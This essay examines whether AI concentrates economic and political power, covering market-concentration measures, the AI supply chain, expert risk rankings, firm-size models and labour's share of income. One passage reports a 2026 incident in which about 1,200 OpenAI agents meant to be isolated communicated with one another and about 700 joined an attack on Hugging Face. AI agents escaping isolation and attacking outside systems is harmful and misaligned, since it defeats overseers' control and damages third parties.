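# AI and the concentration of power: companies, authoritarian states, and whether competition selects for amoral actors

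## What does it mean for power to be concentrated?

Writers in AI governance, economics and political science ask whether AI will give companies, governments or a few people inside them more control over everyone else, and whether rivalry among them would prevent this. These writers make two main claims. The first is that AI gives more power to those who already hold economic or political power. The second is that competition favours actors who ignore the harm they do, so leaving AI to rival firms or governments does not protect the people outside them. Both claims depend on words that people use loosely, especially "power".

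### Power and its forms

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this to fit organisations and states as well as people. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including against resistance. A baker who sells bread to willing customers secures an outcome she favours. If she can raise the price by half and keep every customer because the next bakery is forty miles away, she can secure an outcome against their wishes, which is the kind of power that causes concern. Because power is an ability, a government that could close a newspaper tomorrow has that power even in years when it leaves the newspaper alone.

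Power comes in several forms. Economic power is control over money, jobs and the goods that other people need. Political power is the authority to make and enforce rules, and military power is the means to use force. Informational power, which Stead and Hobbs call epistemic, is control over what people know and believe. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead uses five forms, listing knowledge and narrative separately, and counts some AI systems as holders of power alongside people, states and enterprises. The choice of scheme makes little difference to the two claims, because one form of power so often helps its holder gain another. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how great wealth makes political influence easier to get, and how seizing a government makes it easier to grow rich and control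 information.

Power concentration is a rise in the share of important decisions that a small group can make without others being able to stop it. It is a matter of degree, and it differs from inequality of wealth. A country can have very rich citizens whom its courts and voters still overrule. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a few to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours uses an even stricter threshold, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Someone who thinks that last outcome is far-fetched can consistently believe that concentration in the ordinary sense is already under way.

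### What spreads power

A ruler depends on police officers to make arrests, clerks to process files, and taxpayers to earn income that the state can tax. The owner of a company similarly depends on staff and customers. All of these people can refuse, work slowly, leave or go over to a rival, and that possibility limits what the ruler or owner will attempt, even when everyone cooperates.

Leaders depend on other people's support, and some people's support matters more than others'. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have had to keep the support of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might mount a coup. Company heads have had to keep the support of boards and senior executives. Ordinary people have had weaker influence, through their labour, purchases, military service and cooperation with officials. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project,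 the American atomic bomb programme, involved 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon today involves 1.5 million. Anyone leading a project that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable.

Two other things spread power. Rival countries and companies put pressure on leaders who govern badly, and leaders die.

The need for people's cooperation makes it harder to use power against them, but it does not guarantee their protection. Throughout history, repressive governments have found enough willing soldiers and officials, and 80,000 Hours notes several cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay in barracks. Refusal works when many people refuse together, which is hard to arrange. The worry about AI is that it could do the work of soldiers, clerks and employees, and so make it easier to use power against people.

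### How concentrated is power now?

By the broadest economic measures, power is still fairly dispersed. 80,000 Hours says that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for more than 1 per cent. The United States' share is slightly higher than that, at about 26 per cent ($31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion), according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). When output is adjusted for differences in prices between countries, China has the largest economy, ahead of the United States by 11.7 trillion international dollars, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). Millions of firms and households make the decisions behind American output, so the 26 per cent overstates what any one person or office in the country commands.

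Amazon is the largest company by revenue in Fortune's (2026) ranking. Its sales passed $700 billion in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon beats out Walmart for No. 1 company on Fortune 500* (2026). That is roughly 0.6 per cent of world output, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118.2 trillion for that year. This comparison overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes the full price of goods that other firms made, while national output counts only the value each firm adds.

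On political power, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates how democratic countries are, estimates that 74 per cent of the world's people, around 6 billion, now live in autocracies, according to the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) puts the share in 2005 at 50 per cent. Today, the other 26 per cent have free and fair elections. *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), reports that 19 per cent of the world's people have free elections but badly weakened checks on government otherwise, and only 7 per cent also have courts and legislatures that constrain the executive.

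Our World in Data, a research publication, counts 3.9 billion people with democratic rights in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall. If India were still counted as a democracy, the decline would be much smaller, though more than half of humanity would still live without free elections. AI had little to do with any of this, and the figures are best read as a baseline for measuring its future effects.

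### Measuring concentration in a market

Economists have a standard measure for one narrow kind of concentration. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the squares. Take a market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

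Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The leader in this market sells four times as much as the smallest firm but contributes sixteen times as much to the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. If two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, so merging the two smallest firms above would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and bring the total to 3,400.

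In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department review mergers, and their 2023 guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. According to the National Law Review, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it significantly increases concentration and leaves the index above that line, or if it gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The four-firm market is far over the threshold before any merger. ION Analytics, a financial news service, described a market of six equal firms in which a merger of two would cross the threshold, raising the index from about 1,667 to about 2,222. The agencies had rarely challenged such deals outside the energy sector. Both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines after the change of administration in 2025 instead of returning to the older, laxer thresholds, according to *FTC and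 DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Vedder. Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the FTC applies them to mergers that involve AI.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a poor guide to power in Weber's sense. A market with only one maker of a rare harpsichord part scores 10,000, the maximum, but that maker has power only over harpsichord owners. A company with a modest share of ten important markets may have far more influence over how people live, which the index misses because it measures one market at a time.

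### Amoral actors, selection and adaptation

An amoral actor gives no weight to harm to others except where the harm affects its own profit or power. It need not be malicious, and it may behave very well. If a fine or a boycott makes pollution expensive, an amoral firm stops polluting as promptly as a conscientious one. The two behave differently only when the harm does not affect the firm's own profit or power.

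Suppose a town has ten dry cleaners. Used solvent is poisonous, and a cleaner can either pay a contractor to remove it or pour it down the drain at night, where nobody will trace it. Five owners pay the contractor, and the other five use the drain, which lowers their costs and lets them charge less. Some years later, nine of the ten shops pour their solvent down the drain. This could have happened in two ways.

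In the first, four of the owners who paid have gone out of business, and people who pour have taken over their premises. No individual owner has changed practice. This is selection, in which the population changes because some types survive or grow faster than others. In the second, the same ten owners are still in business, but four who used to pay have looked at their accounts and started to pour. This is adaptation, in which existing actors change what they do under pressure.

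The river is equally dirty either way, but the remedies differ. If the owners adapted, they may still have their scruples, and an inspector who catches everyone would allow four relieved owners to go back to the contractor. If selection removed the owners who had scruples, an inspector can still make the newcomers pay, but they will pour into the river again when the inspections stop.

The one owner who still pays the contractor may survive because hers is the only shop near the station and commuters accept her higher prices. She earns a rent, which in economics means profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. She can spend it on the contractor, but she could just as easily spend it on a boat. The economic argument about competition and morals depends largely on the fact that rent lets an owner afford to act on her scruples but doesn't ensure that she has any.

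### Why the two claims pull against each other

More competition is the obvious remedy for someone worried mainly about the first claim. If many companies and states were at the frontier of AI, none could dictate to the rest, and customers or citizens who disliked one could turn to another. 80,000 Hours lists strong commercial competition among the forces that might keep power spread out, since firms competing for customers would give ordinary people ever better models. For someone worried mainly about the second claim, more competition makes things worse. More rivals mean lower profits, and a developer that delays a product to test it loses ground to one that doesn't. The same page warns that competition or conflict between great powers could rush armies into using autonomous weapons before they have proper safeguards.

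Removing competition does not help much. A single dominant developer or state project could afford to be careful, but no rival could punish it for carelessness, and perhaps nobody could stop it from using its position against everyone else. A rule that binds all competitors equally would let a firm obey it without losing anything to its rivals, but enforcing that rule would take an authority strong enough to discipline every AI developer in the world, which would itself be a remarkable concentration of power.

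Both claims can also be true at once. Three companies with equal market shares would give an index of about 3,333, well into the highly concentrated range, and they might still race each other so hard that none felt able to pause. The public would then have to choose from a few suppliers, none of them scrupulous.

### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study of how experts see these dangers. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel anonymously over several rounds and show members one another's answers between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all of them. The panel considered 24 risks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, members divided 100 percentage points among five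 levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Eighty members claimed expertise in the risk labelled "power centralisation".

That risk came fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. The exact rank means little, because the three risks above it all scored 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44. One of those three was competitive dynamics, the danger that developers or states racing each other will release unsafe systems, so the panel's top five included both sides of the tension between concentrated power and competition. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are (confidence interval 12 to 25 per cent).

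The panel also rated each risk on the assumption that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Under that assumption, the figure for competitive dynamics fell from about 17 per cent to 7, while the figure for power centralisation fell only from 18 to 11. One respondent called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that those who build AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the researchers described these efforts in a single sentence and each expert may have imagined different policies.

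Agreement among the experts was limited. Across all fields, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation among the three risks that concerned them most, which placed it second, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe the answers as "dispersion rather than consensus", and they list power centralisation among the risks on which estimates differed more, because it has no historical base rate. The probabilities may also be too high, because the panellists study AI risk, some of them put themselves forward, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

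Another difficulty is that the study's definition combines the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the experts' written comments vary accordingly. One expert pointed to the weight of ten companies in the American stock market. Another gave a "severe" rating because large firms might squeeze out new AI laboratories and leave investors with losses of between $100 million and $10 billion. Such losses are far less serious than the authoritarian lock-in that the same scale lists at its top level.

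## How concentrated is the AI industry, and could one company pull away?

A company that sells a chatbot often rents its computers from a cloud company. The cloud company buys chips from a designer, the designer relies on a factory in Taiwan, and the factory relies on machines that only one Dutch firm makes. A developer can therefore have a dozen rivals and still depend on a monopolist several steps up the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and found it lowest among the developers of AI models, which is where people debating the issue most often look for it.

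### The supply chain, layer by layer

ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Factories in Taiwan do 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90 per cent of it. One designer, Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, the chips built to run AI.

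| Layer | Leading share | Index (HHI) | Number of equal firms with the same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
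| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The last column is 10,000 divided by the index. For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share, 86%, and squaring 86 gives the lowest value the index could take. Only cloud and models fall below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The cloud figure is a weak proxy for who owns the computers that can train a large model, because it counts revenue from cloud services of every kind.

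The figure for models needs the most caution. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Its users want to be able to switch between models, and the data leave out everyone who goes straight to ChatGPT or Gemini, so the real market is probably more concentrated, with an index above 1,150. An index based on the number of frontier models each organisation released, using data from the research group Epoch AI, is even lower, at around 490 for 2025. But that method gives an obscure model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users, and neither index is based on revenue.

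Many developers compete, but nearly all the leading ones answer to either the Chinese or the American government. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's sample for 2025, and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of about 4,000. Akimitsu reports 5,539 for 2026, based on only 23 models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

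Applications built on top of the models are too varied to form one market, because a legal drafting tool doesn't compete with a tutoring service. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) models what happens when AI makes software cheap to build. Many firms enter, but only a few succeed, because customers have limited attention and tend to choose products that are already popular. This is theory, and it would fit app stores before AI about as well.

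How much a supplier can gain by raising its price depends partly on its product's share of the buyer's costs. China produces 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need. If gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9 per cent to the cost of the chip. China's power over chipmakers comes from its ability to stop selling. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Accelerators, by contrast, make up a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, so their maker can gain a great deal just by charging more.

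### Why the industry may tend towards a few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) is the standard economic analysis of the model layer. It traces the pressure towards concentration to the cost of computing power, data and talent, and to economies of scale and scope.

Economies of scale arise because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving one customer costs $50 a year. A developer with 100 million customers spends $70 on each in the first year, and a rival with 10 million spends $250 on each for the same product. The larger developer's proportional advantage would be greater if serving customers cost almost nothing, as it does with ordinary software, but AI companies use a lot of computing power to answer each request.

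Economies of scope come from using one model for many jobs. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the same analysis, gives the example of a model that plans holidays and also finds errors in code. A firm that has paid for training can enter a new line of business by making small changes to its model, while a specialist has to recover the cost of its model from one kind of customer. In that version, they concluded that the market for the most advanced models was likely to be highly concentrated.

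Data from users may add to the leader's advantage. More users produce more examples of what works, the developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model draws more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop mathematically, with a threshold. While developers trained mainly on public text, which any rival could also collect, the loop was weak and competition survived. Once training relies heavily on people's ratings of answers and on model-generated data, the loop can become strong enough to push the industry towards a single firm. Developers have trained this way for several years, yet the largest firm has only 19 per cent of use on OpenRouter. This is some evidence against the theory, though OpenRouter's customers are the ones such a loop would be least likely to retain.

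The scarcity of chips gives developers and their suppliers a reason to combine. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, describes growing incentives for developers to integrate with chipmakers, data owners and sellers of consumer products. Companies can also integrate without merging. By late 2024, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI while running one of the three largest clouds and selling its own AI products. A cloud company with such a stake earns money when the developer rents its computers and shares in the profit if the developer succeeds. When chips run short, it has a motive to serve its partner first and make rivals wait, a practice economists call foreclosure.

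Anyone who computes an index from the shares in the table counts two developers as independent even if the same cloud company has a stake in both. But these investments also fund challengers. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it needed outside money for computing power, and without such money there might be fewer developers. Whether an investment reduces competition depends on its terms, especially whether the developer can buy computing power elsewhere.

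### Signs of rivalry

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By November 2024 they had revised that account, counting 16 laboratories with models that beat the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people choose the better of two models' answers to the same request.

LMSYS scores work like chess ratings. If two models are Δ points apart, the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring model's answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model then had 1,340 points and Google DeepMind's had 1,303. With a gap of 37 points, people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55 per cent of the time, so customers can barely tell such products apart.

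The lead also changed hands. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, and Google DeepMind took it from OpenAI in early August. OpenAI tended to release an update soon after losing the lead. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) counted about eighteen frontier models released by leading laboratories in eight months.

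Such counts show that no developer has kept a technical advantage for long. They are much weaker evidence about market power, because customers don't all switch whenever the ranking changes. OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue in 2024 even though its models were only marginally better than the next best. The same few companies could also alternate in first place for years without any newcomer joining them. xAI did manage to join them, but its founder had one of the largest fortunes in the world.

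Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge, because customers can run a free model instead. The shorter the lag before open models match the best closed ones, the tighter that limit is. Several of the models that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 were open, so open models took at most 20 months to reach that level. A short lag protects firms that only need last year's abilities from high prices, but it does little for a government worried about what the newest model's owner can do with it. Anyone running an open model at scale also still needs chips, which come from a concentrated part of the supply chain.

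Prices also fell fast. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, or nearly 80 per cent a year. Price cuts are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually lower its prices too. The margin between price and cost is better evidence, and in 2024 many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. Such thin margins fit what economists call Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling nearly the same thing each gain by undercutting the other, until the price reaches the cost of serving one more customer.

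In the example above, that price is $50, which leaves nothing towards the $2 billion spent on training. A firm can survive this only while investors cover the gap or customers will pay extra for something it offers. If investors stop covering the gap, some developers will close or merge. The fierce rivalry of 2024 is therefore compatible with Korinek and Vipra's warning about later concentration, and may even lead to that concentration.

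Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, took a similar view at Yale University on 12 November 2026. According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, he said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. He also described a possible outcome in which large companies can afford to keep investing in AI, smaller ones lose market share, and the owners of a few AI firms collect most of the returns. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* reports him adding that labour's share of American national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60 and 65 per cent. The decline began in 2001, too early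 for AI to have started it, but was especially steep over the past year.

### Could AI make firms larger in every industry?

AI might also concentrate the industries that use it, by weakening an old reason for leaving decisions to many people. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among many people. A shopkeeper knows which regular customer wants peppermint ice cream and which truck is going back half empty, and nobody could gather all such facts in one office in time to use them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI removes much of this obstacle, because it turns local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy and can process far more of that data than any human manager could. Walmart's headquarters, for instance, can now learn from till records what only the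 shopkeeper used to know.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties split the profit afterwards, and a manager who owns her café can bargain for a larger share because she could carry on alone, which makes the effort worthwhile. As long as her knowledge stays in her head, headquarters could not run the café without her even if it owned it, and taking ownership from her would only weaken her reason to learn. Total output is then higher if she owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion.

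Now suppose AI makes her knowledge transferable. Two numbers matter. The first, λ, is how many times more her effort adds when the headquarters controls both cafés instead of one. The second, α, is the fraction of what her effort adds in partnership with the headquarters that she could obtain alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profit by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over the different groups it could join. Under central ownership, the part of the manager's incentive that differs between the two arrangements is λ/6. Under local ownership it is 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both by six gives the condition for central ownership to be better:

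λ > 1 + 3α

If a local manager could get 20 per cent of the value alone, central ownership is better when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If she could get 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 3.4. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds if the headquarters' own effort matters enough. As AI makes more knowledge transferable, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

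The conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that the two managers can't combine without the headquarters. In practice, café owners might form a cooperative, license an AI system and pool their sales records, which would give them at least some of the gains of coordination while they kept their ovens. The model also compares total output, and an arrangement that raises the total may still leave the managers worse off.

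Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their predictions, but economists disagree about whether markets have become more concentrated. Akimitsu reviews work by Autor and colleagues, who found rising concentration in most American sectors since the early 1980s, and by Benkard and colleagues, who found that the typical narrowly defined market became less concentrated between 1994 and 2019. Both findings cover a period when the economy had hardly begun to use the AI in question.

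Access to knowledge is only one limit on a firm's size. People in large organisations also spend time in meetings, misunderstand one another and pursue their own careers. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, three researchers at Google DeepMind, built a model around this second limit. In their worked example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

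where c measures how well the workers coordinate. At c = 0.75, their figure for ordinary human specialists, the best size is six. At 0.97 it is about 57. As c approaches 1 the best size grows without limit, and beyond 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Greater skill at individual tasks raises output but leaves the best size unchanged.

Copies of one AI model might pass that threshold, because they can hand over their complete working notes and need not have rival ambitions. Imas and colleagues therefore describe a scenario in which firms first shrink, as one manager with AI agents does the work of a team, and then quite suddenly give way to giant firms made up mostly of AI. They present this as a consequence of their assumptions, not a forecast. They also assume that new firms can enter freely and that every active firm only breaks even, so the giants in their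 model are efficient but earn no excess profit. The model shows how AI could produce very large firms, but not that those firms could exploit anyone. For them to do so, something would have to keep rivals out, such as a shortage of chips.

### Automated research and a lasting lead

The strongest reason to think one developer could pull away is that AI can help build better AI. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Barr said this could give industry leaders an advantage unprecedented in computing. He presented this as a possible scenario and did not measure the effect.

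Faster research widens a developer's lead only if the leader's better model makes its research faster than the follower's. If one developer is three months ahead and both speed up equally by using their own latest models, the follower still reaches every milestone three months late. If the leader instead made two years of ordinary progress in one year while the follower made only one, the three-month lead would grow to fifteen months. To widen its lead, the leader would also have to keep its better model to itself, because selling access would speed up the follower's research too. But developers earn the money for their next round of training by selling access.

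Automating a laboratory would take thousands of AI agents working together, and results gathered by Imas and colleagues suggest that large teams of agents still perform poorly. Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks in standard tests, often because agents lost information when passing work on. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. According to work by Toby Ord and others in 2026, adding agents yields about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on unsolved mathematical problems said that agents trained in groups easily drift into working separately.

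The 2025 results come from older models, and a July 2026 incident suggests the opposite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite that month's tests as a failure of control. The episode also suggests that agents can organise large-scale joint work without anyone telling them to, although breaking into a computer system gives quicker and clearer feedback than most research does.

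Even excellent automated researchers would need computers for their experiments. A developer whose agents have ten times as many ideas, but who has the same number of chips, can't test them all and has to choose among them more carefully. A research lead therefore lasts longer if the leader also has priority access to chips, which investments between cloud providers and developers could give it.

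### Could one economy outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that automated research and much other work before anyone else might grow faster than the rest for years, and so come to dominate without taking anything by force. Suppose it starts with 25 per cent of world output, close to the American share today, and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 5 per cent. No large economy has sustained anything like 30 per cent. After t years its share is

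0.25 × 1.30^t / (0.25 × 1.30^t + 0.75 × 1.05^t)

At the start, the country produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. That ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.238, each year. The country passes half of world output when the ratio has tripled to 1, which takes about 5 years. It passes 99 per cent when the ratio reaches 99, which takes about 27. By then its economy has grown more than a thousandfold. The rest of the world is between three and four times richer than at the start, but it produces less than 1 per cent of world output.

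A company that began with 1 per cent of world output and kept the same growth advantage would need about 21 years to reach half. Throughout that time, governments could tax it, regulate it or take it over.

The calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts for decades, but it could end much sooner if other countries copied the technology. If they did so after one year and then also grew at 30 per cent, the leader's share of world output would settle at about 29 per cent. It would settle at 39 per cent after a three-year delay and 49 per cent after a five-year delay. The rapid imitation of GPT-4 suggests that the delay for models would be short, but other countries would also need chips and power stations to use them.

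Trade would also narrow the gap. The leader would need minerals, land and other things that AI can't readily multiply, and its growing demand would raise the income of the countries that sell them. It could avoid this only by finding substitutes or taking what it needed.

Physical limits would slow even the leader. According to Akimitsu, American electricity generation grew about 2 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, from 4,007 to 4,430 terawatt-hours, and a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid. An economy growing 30 per cent a year would almost quadruple in that time. Automated engineers might shorten the wait or find ways to use less power, but part of the wait comes from permits and construction, which better ideas alone don't speed up much.

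Other countries could also retaliate, and they would be best able to do so early on, while they still produced most of the world's output. If the leader were the United States, its chip supply would depend on ASML's scanners from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, and gallium from China.

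## What leverage do workers and voters keep if AI does the work?

If an economy grew by 30 per cent a year, its workers could get richer every year while receiving a shrinking share of its income. Their standard of living depends on what their wages can buy, but their influence over employers and governments depends more on how badly others need their work, spending and taxes.

### Wages and shares of income

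Economists often treat production as a list of tasks that a person or a machine can do. In the simplest model, customers spend the same amount on every task, whatever its price. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, then equals the share of tasks that people do.

Suppose 100 workers do 60 per cent of the tasks in an economy that produces 100 units. They earn 60 units in total, or 0.6 each, and owners receive the other 40. AI then takes over tasks until people do only 20 per cent of them, and output rises fourfold to 400. The workers now earn 80 units, or 0.8 each, which is a third more. Owners receive 320 units, eight times as much as before, and their share of income rises from 40 to 80 per cent.

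The workers gain only because output grew so much. When the labour share falls to a third of its old level, output has to triple to keep the average wage the same. If output had only doubled, wages would have fallen by a third. Paul Krugman recounts that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about the machines of the Industrial Revolution for a similar reason. Ricardo concluded that they could lower wages even as they raised total output. Economists still disagree about whether he was right, partly because the records from early nineteenth-century Britain are sparse.

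Even when wages rise, workers lose some of their influence as customers. In the example, their share of the income that firms compete for falls from 60 per cent to 20. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment, meaning that people can buy as much as before, or more, but have less influence over what the economy produces. Disempowerment becomes absolute if businesses run by AI bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The owners in the example are also people, so at first influence only passes from many people to few. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners would then come under pressure to hand their own decisions to AI systems, because firms that kept close human oversight would be slower than their rivals.

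### If some tasks still need people

When something becomes cheap, customers often spend less on it in total. Machines made flour cheap, and households now spend a much smaller part of their income on bread. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily customers and firms switch towards whatever has become cheaper. If machine tasks become k times cheaper relative to human ones, the ratio of spending on machine tasks to spending on human tasks changes by a factor of

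k^(σ − 1)

In the economy above, the ratio after automation is 80 to 20, or 4. Suppose machine tasks then become 16 times cheaper relative to human ones, while people keep the same fifth of the tasks.

| Elasticity (σ) | New ratio of machine to human spending | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 50% |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 1.5% |

In the first row, human tasks are bottlenecks. A hospital that gets its diagnoses almost free still needs a nurse at each bedside, so it spends most of the money it saves on hiring nurses and bidding up their pay. Nurses could also close the hospital by walking out, which gives them more bargaining power than their numbers alone would give them. In the last row, the hospital finds ways to use more diagnosis and less nursing.

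The good result in the first row depends on people keeping their fifth of the tasks, because human labor stops being the bottleneck once a robot can do the nursing as well.

### The argument over *Capital in the 22nd Century*

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes an economy in which no such bottleneck remains. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A carpenter has two hands, so a third hammer is of little use to her. As owners accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and the carpenter's pay rose, which kept inequality from growing without limit. Most of the evidence supports them on this. They cite a review of 2,419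 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour.

Extra tools are normally less useful without extra workers to use them, which limits the share of income that goes to the tools' owners. If robots can do the work, extra tools stay useful and that limit disappears. Trammell and Patel expect owners' share of income to approach 100 per cent, after which a person's income would depend almost entirely on what she or her parents owned when the change came.

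The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth paid the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

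They expect the real outcome to be even more unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which contribute nothing to a robot factory. Much of the wealth from AI is also growing inside private companies, where only large investors can buy shares. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring modern equipment to workers who lacked it.

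Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise owners' share of income but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. The share would reach 100 per cent if people became worthless at every task, or if capital grew without limit. For capital to keep growing, the return on one more machine must always cover its loss of value plus the return savers require for waiting. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers require 3 per cent, each additional machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, however many there already are. Albrecht thinks owners' share might instead level off at 50, 60 or 70 per cent.

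The 33 per cent hurdle is easier to clear than it looks, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also lets savers buy better ones the next year. If capital's share levelled off at 70 per cent, labour's share would still fall by half, from 60 per cent to 30. Albrecht's objection matters more for policy, because wages would remain a large source of income that a government could protect or tax.

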